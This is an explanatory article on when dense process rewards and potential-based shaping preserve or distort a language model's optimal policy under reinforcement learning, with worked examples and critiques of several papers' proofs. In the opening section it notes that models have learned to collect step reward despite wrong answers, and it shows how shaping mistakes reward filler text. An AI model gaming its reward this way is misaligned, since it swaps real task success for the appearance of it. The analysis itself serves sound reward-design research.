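# When dense process rewards preserve or distort the optimal policy of a language model

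## What does it mean for a step reward to change the optimal policy?

In reinforcement learning, a system does something, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, largely to improve mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps of reasoning. The simplest kind of reward, an outcome reward, is one number for the whole response, based only on the final answer. A program compares the model's answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

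A response may run to dozens of steps, and an outcome reward of 0 at the end does not show which of them went wrong. Many developers therefore add process rewards, which are numbers for individual reasoning steps (or individual turns, if the model is an agent with tools). These usually come from a second trained model, called a process reward model (PRM), which takes the prompt and the steps so far and scores the latest step.

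Process rewards can speed up learning, but they also change the quantity that training maximises. A response can now earn reward for steps that score well even if its answer is wrong, and several teams have seen models learn to do this. The behaviour with the highest total reward may therefore no longer be the one that gets the most answers right. We can often determine mathematically whether the two differ, but only with exact definitions.

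### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to text. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or word fragment. The next state is the prefix with that token appended. An episode ends when the model emits a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state, is the language model itself.

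Step rewards are easier to work with if a whole reasoning step, such as a line or a paragraph, is treated as one action. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) connects this description to the one that treats each token as an action. A step's reward is placed on its last token, and its other tokens get zero reward. An outcome reward is placed on the last token of the response.

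The transition from one prefix to the next is deterministic, so all the randomness is in the policy. If a first step leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, that figure describes how the model tends to continue from there, and it changes when training changes the model. Prefixes only grow, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Even if it writes the same useless sentence ten times, each repetition makes a new, longer prefix. There are also a great many prefixes. Pan and colleagues point out that a PRM must score states unlike any in its training data, increasingly so as the policy moves away from its starting point.

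The return of a response is the sum of all the rewards it collects. For a response of T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all language-model training sets it to 1. Responses are finite, so the sum stays finite without discounting, and a smaller γ would favour short responses because a correct answer would earn less the later it came. The return-to-go from step t is the same sum started at step t. It leaves out earlier rewards, which step t could not have influenced.

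A policy is optimal for a given reward if no other policy has a higher expected return. It is outcome-optimal if it maximises the expected outcome reward, which is the probability of a correct final answer when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A step reward changes the optimal policy in a way that should worry a developer when it gives the highest expected return to a policy that is not outcome-optimal.

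Many training objectives contain one more term, a KL penalty. It is a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the objective as

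J = E[return] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers can leave it out, as the objective in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does. With the penalty in place, even a flawless outcome reward usually has a maximiser that falls short of outcome-optimal, because the best compromise keeps some probability on whatever the reference model tends to write. Claims about optimal policies are therefore normally claims about the case β = 0.

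### How a reward becomes an update

Policy-gradient methods let the model generate a response and then adjust its parameters to make each step more or less probable. The adjustment for the step a_t taken from prefix s_t is proportional to A_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t), where π is the policy and A_t measures how well the response went from that step on. The oldest version uses the return-to-go as A_t, which is correct on average but very noisy. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average return from the same prefix. The difference estimates the advantage, which is how much better the step is than the policy's average from that prefix. A reward on one step also affects the adjustments for earlier steps, because it counts in their returns-to-go.

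Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, with 64 responses per question. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four with one correct answer, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a sound step in a failed response becomes less likely along with the rest. If all the responses succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason for wanting step rewards. *DeepSeekMath* also has a process version, which standardises each step score using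 the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the standardised scores from its own step to the end.

### What a step score measures

Step scores come from people, from sampling, or from another language model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried all three in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. For human labels, they used PRM800K, a public dataset in which annotators marked the steps of solutions to mathematics problems. For sampling, they had a model finish each partial solution eight times. A "soft" label is the fraction of those attempts that reached the correct answer, while a "hard" label counts the step as correct if at least one did. For the third method, they prompted a large model to judge whether each step was correct. Other judges use a rubric, a list of criteria that people write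 or a model generates.

These methods measure different things. Human annotators and judges usually try to judge whether a step is correct, while sampled continuations estimate how likely the model generating them is to succeed from a given prefix. These measures can disagree, because a capable model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail even from a good prefix. A step can also be correct without raising the chance of success, such as a true remark that does not help solve the problem.

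Zhang and colleagues found that the labelling method affects the trained PRM. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step in a solution, their PRM trained on human labels averaged 56.5 out of 100. The judge-labelled PRM averaged 46.5 and the one trained on labels from sampled continuations 40.1, although both had about three times as much data. When the PRMs picked the best of eight finished solutions, the order reversed, with the human-labelled PRM correct 64.9 per cent of the time, the judge-labelled one 65.3 and the sampling-labelled one 65.9. These gaps are too small to be strong evidence, and a plain majority vote among the eight got 66.2. The gaps on ProcessBench are large, and the judge and the sampling method labelled the same solutions, so different data cannot explain the gap between those two PRMs.

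### An example with two openings

The later arguments are easier to check with a small example. A model can start its solution to a problem with either step X or step Y. It can then add any number of filler steps, such as restating the question, before giving its answer.

| Step | Chance of a correct final answer | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Opening X | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Opening Y | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Filler, repeatable | no effect | 0.2 |
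| Answer | – | not scored |

Suppose the way the model continues after the opening stays fixed, so that policies differ only in the opening and the amount of filler. (Real training would improve the continuations too, and a policy that always wrote a correct solution would beat any policy considered here.) A policy that opens with X with probability q gets the right answer with probability 0.5 + 0.1q, which is highest at q = 1. Always opening with X is therefore outcome-optimal, with any amount of filler, because filler doesn't affect success.

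The PRM prefers Y, but it isn't necessarily a bad PRM. Y might be a tidy, obviously valid piece of algebra that leads into a hard calculation, while X is a loosely justified substitution that works more often. A PRM trained to recognise correct steps would then be correct to score Y higher. A PRM trained on success rates could also rank the two in the wrong order. Under Zhang and colleagues' hard labels, X would count as correct 99.9% of the time and Y 99.6%, which is almost the same. The soft labels are better in principle, but with eight samples each has a standard error of about 0.17, which is larger than the 0.1 difference between X and Y.

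With a KL penalty, the optimal policy uses both openings even without a PRM. If the reference model opens with X and Y equally often and β is 0.1, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty picks X about 73% of the time, considering only the opening.

### Three claims about preserving the optimum

Someone who says that a step reward "preserves the optimal policy" may mean that the set of optimal policies is unchanged, that the ranking of all policies is unchanged, or that training produces the same policy.

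A step reward preserves the set of optimal policies if exactly the same policies are optimal with and without it. In the example, these are the policies that always open with X, with any amount of filler. If a developer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every filler step, only the policies that always open with X and add no filler remain optimal. The set has shrunk, so strictly speaking the reward has not preserved it, but the answers are no less correct. The change is harmful if a policy that sometimes opens with Y becomes optimal.

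An unchanged ranking is a stronger condition than an unchanged set of optimal policies, because the new reward must put every pair of policies in the same order as before. If the penalty of 0.01 per filler step applies only after Y, the optimal set stays the same but the ranking changes. Suppose one policy always opens with Y and adds no filler, while another opens with X a fifth of the time and otherwise writes Y and twenty filler steps. By outcome reward, the second policy is better, 0.52 to 0.50. With the penalty, it drops to 0.36 and ranks below the first. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general relation that two rewards with the same ranking of policies always have the same optimal policies, but two rewards with the same optimal policies can rank other policies differently.

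In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that training algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, including suboptimal ones. When a run stops early, the policy it has reached depends on how the reward ranks those suboptimal policies.

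The two conditions coincide for a reward term that preserves the optimal policies whatever reward it is added to, provided the agent can choose which state comes next, as a model writing text can. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that such a term must add the same total to every trajectory from a given starting state, so it preserves the ranking as well. This result does not apply to the filler penalty, which is harmless for this particular outcome reward but not for all rewards. The proof assumes trajectories that never end, so applying it to finite responses takes some care.

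Neither condition determines which policy training reaches. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score whole responses. They proved that even if a reward model orders every pair of responses correctly, and so has the same optimal policies as the true reward, training on it can be arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies the bound by ten. In experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, they also found cases where a less accurate reward with higher variance produced a better policy than the true reward did. A distorted reward may therefore improve the policy more for a while, but that isn't evidence that its optimal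 policy is the right one.

These claims are easy to confuse, and a guarantee for some step rewards may not hold for others. Potential-based reward shaping provably preserves the optimal policies, but the theorem, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, covers only rewards of one particular form. A PRM score takes that form only if the developer builds the reward that way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nonetheless describes PRMs as a direct application of this method and concludes that the proof makes them "a principled approach to dense reward in reasoning tasks".

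## Which step rewards are guaranteed to leave the optimum unchanged?

Potential-based shaping began as a fix for step rewards that taught the wrong behaviour. The standard example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

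Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on the 1999 paper of the same name, illustrates the problem with a row of positions leading to a goal. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. Adding 3 for each move along the row in the right direction is meant to speed up learning. But a forward move then earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so each round trip earns 1, and an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than one that goes to the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move in the wrong direction fixes this, because a round trip then earns −2, as it did with the original rewards.

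### The theorem and its proof

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this repair into a general method in their 1999 paper. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. A step that leads from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem is that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let s₀ be the prompt and s₁ to s_T the prefixes after each of a response's T steps. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

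[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). Suppose for now that a finished response has potential zero. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every policy's expected return on that prompt shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

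The same cancellation works from any later prefix. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking step a at prefix s and following the policy afterwards, and let Q′(s, a) be the same quantity with the extra reward included. Starting the sum at s gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term does not depend on a, so it changes neither the order of the steps available at s nor the gaps between their values. Advantages therefore stay the same, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and the potential behaves much like a baseline. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy. A policy that falls 0.02 short of the best return still falls 0.02 short with the extra reward. Potential-based shaping thus preserves the ranking of all policies, which is a stronger result than the theorem states.

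The proof doesn't require Φ to be a good estimate of anything. Φ could be a PRM's score, the number of commas in the prefix, or a set of random numbers chosen before training. Ng, Harada and Russell tried two potentials in a grid world where an agent walks to a corner. One was their estimate of the remaining reward, and the other was half that estimate. The two can't both be accurate, but the theorem covers both. A bad potential can still mislead the learner for a long time, because the theorem only concerns which policy is optimal, not how training reaches it.

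A potential that changes during training, or that depends on the action as well as the state, preserves the optimum only under further conditions. The extra reward must also be added to the outcome reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* does not extend the theorem to learned rewards that replace the original one. If a developer trained on F alone, with zero potential at the end, every response to a prompt would earn the same total, so every policy would be optimal.

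### Why the last potential has to be zero

The assumption about finished responses matters more for language models than for many other systems. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows. A language model's response ends after a few dozen steps, usually with γ = 1, so the leftover term does not shrink. If one finished response has potential 0.9 and another has 0.5, the leftover term adds 0.4 more to the first response's total reward than to the second's, regardless of their answers.

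*A Unified Framework* credits Marek Grześ (2017) with showing that this leftover can change the policy a learner converges to. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The survey also warns that a learned potential will not meet this condition by itself. A PRM is a learned potential, and it scores a finished solution based on its text, so the developer has to overwrite that score with zero. The shaping reward for the last step is then 0 − Φ(s_(T−1)), which cancels the total shaping reward from the earlier steps if the prompt's potential is zero.

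With γ = 1, the potential of finished responses can be any constant, as long as they all share it. In Klassen's repaired row of positions, the goal has a potential of 9, which is harmless because every path ends there. With γ below 1, the constant must be zero. If γ is 0.99 and every finished response has potential 1, the discounted potential is about 0.90 for a response of ten steps and 0.37 for one of a hundred, so it favours short responses.

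The example with two openings shows how the reward for an opening is cancelled later. The potential is zero at the prompt, equals the PRM's score after the opening (0.5 for X, 0.9 for Y), stays the same through filler, and returns to zero after the answer. With γ = 1, the rewards are as follows.

| | Opening X | Opening Y |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for the opening | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Extra reward for each filler step | 0 | 0 |
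| Extra reward for the answer | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Expected outcome reward | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected return | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Y receives more reward at first, but more is subtracted at the end. After X, the model can expect a further 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. After Y, it can expect 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which is negative because the potential of 0.9 was higher than the expected final reward of 0.5. Always opening with X remains optimal, however much filler the model adds.

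The optimum stays the same even if the potential gives filler a low score. Suppose the potential drops to 0.2, the PRM's score for filler, as soon as the model restates the question. After X, the first filler step then earns −0.3, later ones earn 0, and the answer earns −0.2. With the 0.5 for the opening, these rewards still sum to zero. But if the developer forgets to zero the final potential and leaves it at the opening's score, the expected returns become 1.1 for X and 1.4 for Y, which changes the optimum.

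### For text, only the totals matter

Under most reward schemes, a cyclist can reach the same spot by different routes and collect a different total reward on each. Such rewards are not potential differences, because no single value for the spot would fit all the routes. One example is a reward for moving towards the goal with no penalty for moving away.

A prefix, by contrast, has only one history, since it contains every step that led to it. Let Φ(prefix) be the sum of the step rewards up to that prefix, starting from zero at the prompt. With γ = 1, the reward for each step is then the next prefix's potential minus the current one's. (For γ below 1, the same construction works if the running total is rescaled at each step.) Any step reward for text, even one for using exclamation marks, can therefore be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), whereas many step rewards for a bicycle cannot.

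The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the terminal condition. Under this choice of Φ, the potential of a finished response is its total process reward, so the condition requires **the total process reward to be the same for every finished response to a given prompt**. The total may differ between prompts, because the model does not choose its prompts.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general form of this. They show that two rewards for the same task give returns that differ by the same constant k on every possible trajectory if and only if the rewards differ by potential-based shaping in which every starting state has potential k. This ignores transitions that can never occur. They assume tasks that never end and γ below 1, and treat a finished episode as a state that repeats itself without reward. Finite responses with γ = 1 fall outside those assumptions, but the running total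 can be used directly as the potential, which makes the proof shorter.

A developer can check this condition without thinking about potentials by sampling several responses to one prompt, adding up the process rewards of each, and comparing the sums. If any two sums differ, the theorem's guarantee does not apply, whatever formula produced the scores. Equal sums in a sample do not prove that all responses have equal sums. Raw PRM scores between 0 and 1 will nearly always fail this check because longer or tidier responses have higher totals. This leaves a gap in the argument of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which takes the theorem to cover PRMs in general.

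A process reward that passes this test can change only when reward arrives. It can give a promising step a bonus early, but later rewards must cancel that bonus. A method that spreads the outcome reward over the steps also passes if the step rewards add up to the original 1 or 0, because the difference between the new and old rewards then sums to zero for every response. *A Unified Framework* classifies such redistribution separately from shaping and requires a separate proof that it leaves the optimum unchanged. For text, showing that the difference sums to zero is sufficient proof.

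When an agent uses tools, the same action can lead to different prefixes, because the result of a web search, for example, is partly random. Skalse and colleagues show that moving reward between an action's possible results changes no expected return if the action's average reward stays the same. A bonus that depends on what the search happens to return therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it averages zero for every query, even though the totals of individual episodes differ.

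### What the converse says

By the second half of the 1999 theorem, if an extra reward is not a potential difference, adding it changes the optimum in at least one task. People often overstate this result, which does not imply that the optimum changes in every task, or in the developer's. *A Unified Framework* describes the potential form as necessary only for guaranteeing an unchanged optimum without any assumptions about the state transitions or the original reward.

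In text generation the rule for the next state is fixed, so a task where the process reward changes the optimum can differ only in its outcome reward. Such an outcome reward can easily be constructed whenever two responses to the same prompt collect different total process rewards. Suppose the first response collects d more than the second. Choose an outcome reward that gives the second response d/2 more than the first and gives all other responses far less. The second response is best under the outcome reward alone, but the first comes out ahead by d/2 once the process reward is added. Equal totals are therefore necessary, as well as sufficient, for a process reward to be safe with any outcome reward. The general theorem of Jenner and colleagues includes the same requirement for trajectories that never end, and this argument proves it for finite ones.

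The penalty of 0.01 per filler step leaves the optimal policy unchanged in the example, but its total differs between responses, so it would change the optimal policy under some other outcome reward. If each of the first few restatements of the question raised the chance of success by half a percentage point, the optimal policy under the outcome reward alone would restate the question. Adding the penalty would make it optimal not to, because the penalty for each restatement would exceed the gain.

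### When the totals differ and the best policy survives

A process reward without the guarantee may still leave the optimal policy unchanged. In the example, X has an expected outcome reward 0.1 higher than Y, so X stays optimal under any process reward whose total favours Y by less than 0.1. If responses that open with Y collect 0.08 more process reward, X is still ahead by 0.02 in total.

This margin depends on the model, however. If training improves the continuations after Y until the two openings differ by only 0.05, the same 0.08 makes Y optimal. A model that can produce a correct response every time has a margin of 1 over any wrong answer, because the outcome reward is 1 or 0. For that model, process totals that differ by less than 1 across all responses to a prompt cannot make a wrong answer optimal. But raw scores summed over thirty steps can easily differ by more than 1, and few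 models are that reliable on hard problems.

Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for the set of optimal policies to stay the same. Let r be the new reward for a step from s to s′, with everything included. There must be some function Ψ such that

r + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for precisely those steps that were optimal under the original reward. (If the next state is partly random, the left side is an average.) Ψ is the best return available from each state under the new reward. An optimal step must lose none of it, and any other step must lose something, though it doesn't matter how much. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this as freedom to pick an arbitrary new value function and then fit the rewards to it.

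This condition is far looser than equal totals, but it is hard to use when designing a reward. A developer must know which steps are optimal to check the equality, and would not need the step reward if they knew that. A developer can use potential-based shaping without knowing the optimal steps. *Partial Identifiability* stresses that this shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition rule and any distribution of starting states.

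Step rewards with unequal totals are sometimes still guaranteed to leave the optimum unchanged. *Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to choose which input features a classifier should use. The agent adds one feature at a time and receives a final reward that falls as the classifier makes more errors, both on ordinary data and on data with added noise. To make this reward less sparse, the agent is also rewarded after each choice for the change in the same measure. These step rewards have the potential form, but the final potential equals the final reward instead of zero, so good selections collect more extra reward than bad ones. With γ = 1, the step rewards add up to the final reward, which doubles the return for every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged.

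The same holds for text whenever the total process reward equals k + b × (outcome reward), where k and b are constants and b is greater than −1. The return is then k + (1 + b) × (outcome reward), which ranks all policies in the original order. Skalse and colleagues prove that shifts and positive rescalings of the return are the only changes that preserve every preference between probability mixtures of trajectories. A policy for text is such a mixture because it assigns a probability to each finished response. So for a single prompt and a given outcome reward, no other form of total process reward keeps the full ranking. They again assume endless tasks, but the argument about mixtures does not rely on that.

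### Under a KL penalty, scale matters too

All of this assumed β = 0. With a KL penalty, the optimum for text has a simple formula. Let π_ref be the reference model and R(y) the return of a finished response y. The policy that maximises expected return minus the penalty is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. To derive this, substitute R(y) = β log(Z · π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) into the objective. The π_ref terms cancel and leave

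J = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

Adding a constant k to every return multiplies both exp(R(y)/β) and Z by exp(k/β), so the factors cancel. A process reward that adds up to the same total for every response therefore leaves the probability of every response under the optimal policy unchanged. In the example with β = 0.1, where the reference model used both openings equally, the optimal policy still picks X 73% of the time after shaping.

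With a KL penalty, any difference in total process reward between responses that the reference model could produce moves the optimum for every outcome reward, so the weaker case no longer applies. The new optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((R(y) + P(y))/β), where P(y) is the total process reward, and it matches the old one only if P is constant over those responses. The extra 0.08 for Y left X optimal when there was no penalty, but with β = 0.1 it cuts the share of X from 73% to 55%.

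Rescaling the reward, which was harmless before, now changes the optimal policy as well. Multiplying the return by c gives exp(cR(y)/β), the same as dividing β by c. In the example, doubling the return, as in *Robusta*, would have the same effect as halving β to 0.05 and would raise the share of X from 73% to 88%. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result for a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random, which is closely related to the KL penalty. Under that bonus, potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but rescaling the reward generally changes it.

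A developer can rescale the outcome reward by accident. Suppose the training reward is half the outcome reward plus half a process reward with the same total for every response. The process term shifts every return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the optimum. But the outcome reward is now half its former size, so the model trains as if β had doubled to 0.2. The optimal share of X falls to 62%, even though the process reward satisfies the terminal condition.

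## How can a difference-shaped reward lose its guarantee?

Several recent papers on training language models propose rewarding the difference between two prefix scores and cite the 1999 theorem as justification. The theorem's guarantee holds only if four other conditions are met. The finished response must have a potential of zero, and the shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the return. A prefix must have the same potential when the model reaches it as when the model leaves it, and that potential must not depend on the model's next step. Published methods break most of these conditions, sometimes by design.

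### A potential left on the finished response

Forgetting to zero the final potential made the wrong opening optimal in the earlier example, and the same slip can hide inside a proof. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model to judge how well a chain of reasoning is organised, separately from whether its answer is right. They kept only solutions with correct answers, had a larger language model compare them in pairs, and trained on 103,000 of these comparisons. During reinforcement learning, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

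1 − α + αq,

where q is the reward model's score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. With their setting of α = 0.2, a correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that this reward has exactly the same optimal policies as plain correctness. Their proof defines the potential of a prefix as its quality score if the final answer is correct, and as zero otherwise. They find that the differences sum to the quality score of the finished response (times γ^T), but the terminal condition is meant to remove this leftover term. The term is larger for a tidy correct solution than for a messy one, so the reward fails the equal-totals test and the 1999 theorem does not cover it. The proof also treats the potential as a function of the prefix alone, even though a half-written solution does not determine whether its answer will be correct.

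Setting the last potential to zero would not fix the method. The method gives GRPO one number per response, so the differences would cancel and the quality score would drop out.

The theorem as stated is false. If a prompt has two correct solutions with different quality scores, a policy that always writes the lower-scoring one is optimal for correctness but not for the new reward. A weaker claim does hold: if a correct response exists and the policy can write any response, every policy that is optimal for the new reward is also optimal for correctness, because only correct answers can earn a reward.

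A real model does not have that freedom. In the example with two openings and fixed continuations, suppose correct solutions score 0.05 after X and 0.95 after Y. The expected rewards are then 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486 for X and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for Y, so Y becomes optimal. A correct answer never loses more than a fifth of its value, so the new optimum keeps at least 80% of the best attainable success rate.

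In the paper's experiments, adding the quality score to the correctness reward raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.0% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 20.4% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are evidence that the reward is useful for training, but not that the theorem is correct.

### A shaping discount that differs from the return's

A developer who copies the shaping formula from a textbook might put γ = 0.9 in it although the return has no discount. The extra rewards then add up to

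0.9Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − 0.1 × [Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_(T−1))].

Even when the potential is zero at the prompt and at the end, each prefix in between subtracts a tenth of its potential from the return. The table shows the expected returns in the example, where adding filler leaves the potential at the opening's value. The last column uses the PRM score minus 1 as the potential, except at the prompt and the end, where it is still zero.

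| Policy | Potential = PRM score | Potential = PRM score − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X, no filler | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| X, ten filler steps | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Y, no filler | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Y, ten filler steps | −0.49 | 0.61 |

With this mismatch in discounts, positive potentials penalize extra steps and negative potentials reward them. If the discounts matched, subtracting 1 from every intermediate potential would not change the optimal policy. Here, it turns a reward that discourages filler into one whose optimal policy writes filler until just before the length limit.

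The tax can also make the worse opening score higher, even if the potentials are perfectly accurate. Suppose the potentials equal the true success rates, 0.6 for opening X and 0.5 for opening Y, and a solution passes through twenty intermediate prefixes after either opening. The tax is larger on prefixes that are more likely to succeed, so it totals 1.2 after X and 1.0 after Y. The expected return is then 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 for X and 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 for Y.

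Negative potentials occur in practice. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how much text remains. For a prefix with l tokens remaining, the target is −(1 − γ^l), which is near −1 far from the end and rises to 0 at the end. They propose using this value as a potential that would reward progress towards finishing, and they specify that the return and the shaping term must share one discount factor.

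This requirement matters here because, without it, a signal meant to mark progress towards the end of a response would reward longer responses. The target obeys Φ(s) = −(1 − γ) + γΦ(s′), so the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is exactly 1 − γ for every token. (For a predicted value, this holds on average under the policy that supplied the training data.) If the return has no discount, these rewards add up to (1 − γ) times the length of the response. With γ = 0.99, a hundred extra tokens would earn as much as a correct answer.

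### A deliberate mismatch

In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) deliberately mismatch the discounts. They argue that strictly preserving the original optimum is a mistake because the outcome reward does not penalize long reasoning. Their method cuts each response into segments at points where the model is unsure of the next token. At each cut, it has the model answer immediately several times and uses the fraction of correct answers as the potential. Each segment has its own discount, which falls linearly from 1 to a minimum of 0.9 as the segment gets longer.

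If a segment raises the potential by Δ, its shaping reward is γΔ − (1 − γ)Φ(s). Ai and colleagues call the subtracted term, (1 − γ)Φ(s), a "reasoning tax". It is close to zero early in a hard problem, when the model has little chance of success, and grows once the model could already answer. A segment that raises the success rate from 5/8 to 7/8 earns 0.25 with no discount and about 0.16 when γ is at its floor.

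After training with SHAPE, Qwen3-4B averaged 77.5% on five mathematics benchmarks with 7,404 tokens per response, compared with 74.4% and 9,650 tokens after training with GRPO. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained 2.6 and 3.8 percentage points and used about 31% fewer tokens. A fixed discount of 0.9 shortened responses less, leaving them 13% longer than SHAPE's on one set of competition problems and 22% longer on another. This is probably because SHAPE cuts long and short responses into the same number of segments, so a fixed discount per segment doesn't depend on response length.

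Ai and colleagues accept that the variable discount changes the optimal policy, and they prove a weaker property instead. If the weight α on the shaping term is below 0.5, every correct response has a higher total reward than every incorrect one. They set α to 0.3. As with the quality score for correct answers, this is enough for a policy that can always find a correct response, but among less reliable policies, a more accurate one may still receive a lower average reward.

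They also derive a lower limit for the discount. With eight trial answers, the smallest improvement near the end is from 7/8 to 1, and the model would lose reward for making it if the discount were below 0.875. Accuracy collapsed when they lowered the discount's floor to 0.7, and they describe this collapse as mathematically inevitable. That seems too strong, because they report no collapse with a floor of 0.8, which is also below the limit.

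SHAPE also departs from the theorem by updating each segment with the outcome reward plus only that segment's own difference, leaving out the differences of later segments. In the example with two openings (at full weight and without a discount), X would then get credit of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and Y 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, the same as if the developer had forgotten to zero the final potential. The later subtraction still happens, but it doesn't affect the opening's update. SHAPE avoids this error as long as its potentials are good estimates of success, since those would rank X above Y, but the 1999 theorem doesn't require the potentials to be accurate.

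### Potentials that change during training

Developers often retrain a PRM as the policy improves, and the potential then changes with it. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that this need not cost the guarantee. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give their form of the reward as

F = γΦ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived at s and t + 1 the time at which it arrives at s′. Each potential carries the date of arrival, so the amount subtracted on leaving a prefix is the amount added on reaching it, and the sum still telescopes.

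Suppose the PRM scores the prefix after Y at 0.9, and an update lowers this score to 0.4 before the model takes its next step. If the developer looks up the score again, the response gains 0.9 and then loses only 0.4, for a net gain of 0.5. This raises the expected return for Y to 1.0, above the 0.6 for X. Storing the first score and reusing it prevents this. The problem cannot arise if one version of the PRM scores the whole response, but an agent's task may run long enough to span an update.

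Different versions can also assign different potentials to the same prompt. If the prompt's potential rises from 0.3 to 0.6, every new response receives a total reward 0.3 lower than an identical old one. This offset is harmless within a group scored by one version, but it would distort a comparison with stored responses. Fixing the prompt's potential at zero removes the offset.

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, there is still little theoretical guidance on how changing potentials interact with stored experience or learned value estimates. For instance, a value network trained under the old potential has learned returns offset by that potential, so its estimates are wrong until it adjusts to the new one. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value network.

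The Length Value Model's predictions depend on the policy, because less text remains to be written once the policy starts to give shorter answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend training the model first and then freezing it, since the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. Devlin and Kudenko's result suggests that the guarantee could survive such updates with correct bookkeeping, so stability is the stronger reason for freezing the model. Zhang and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning with the model, so their advice is untested.

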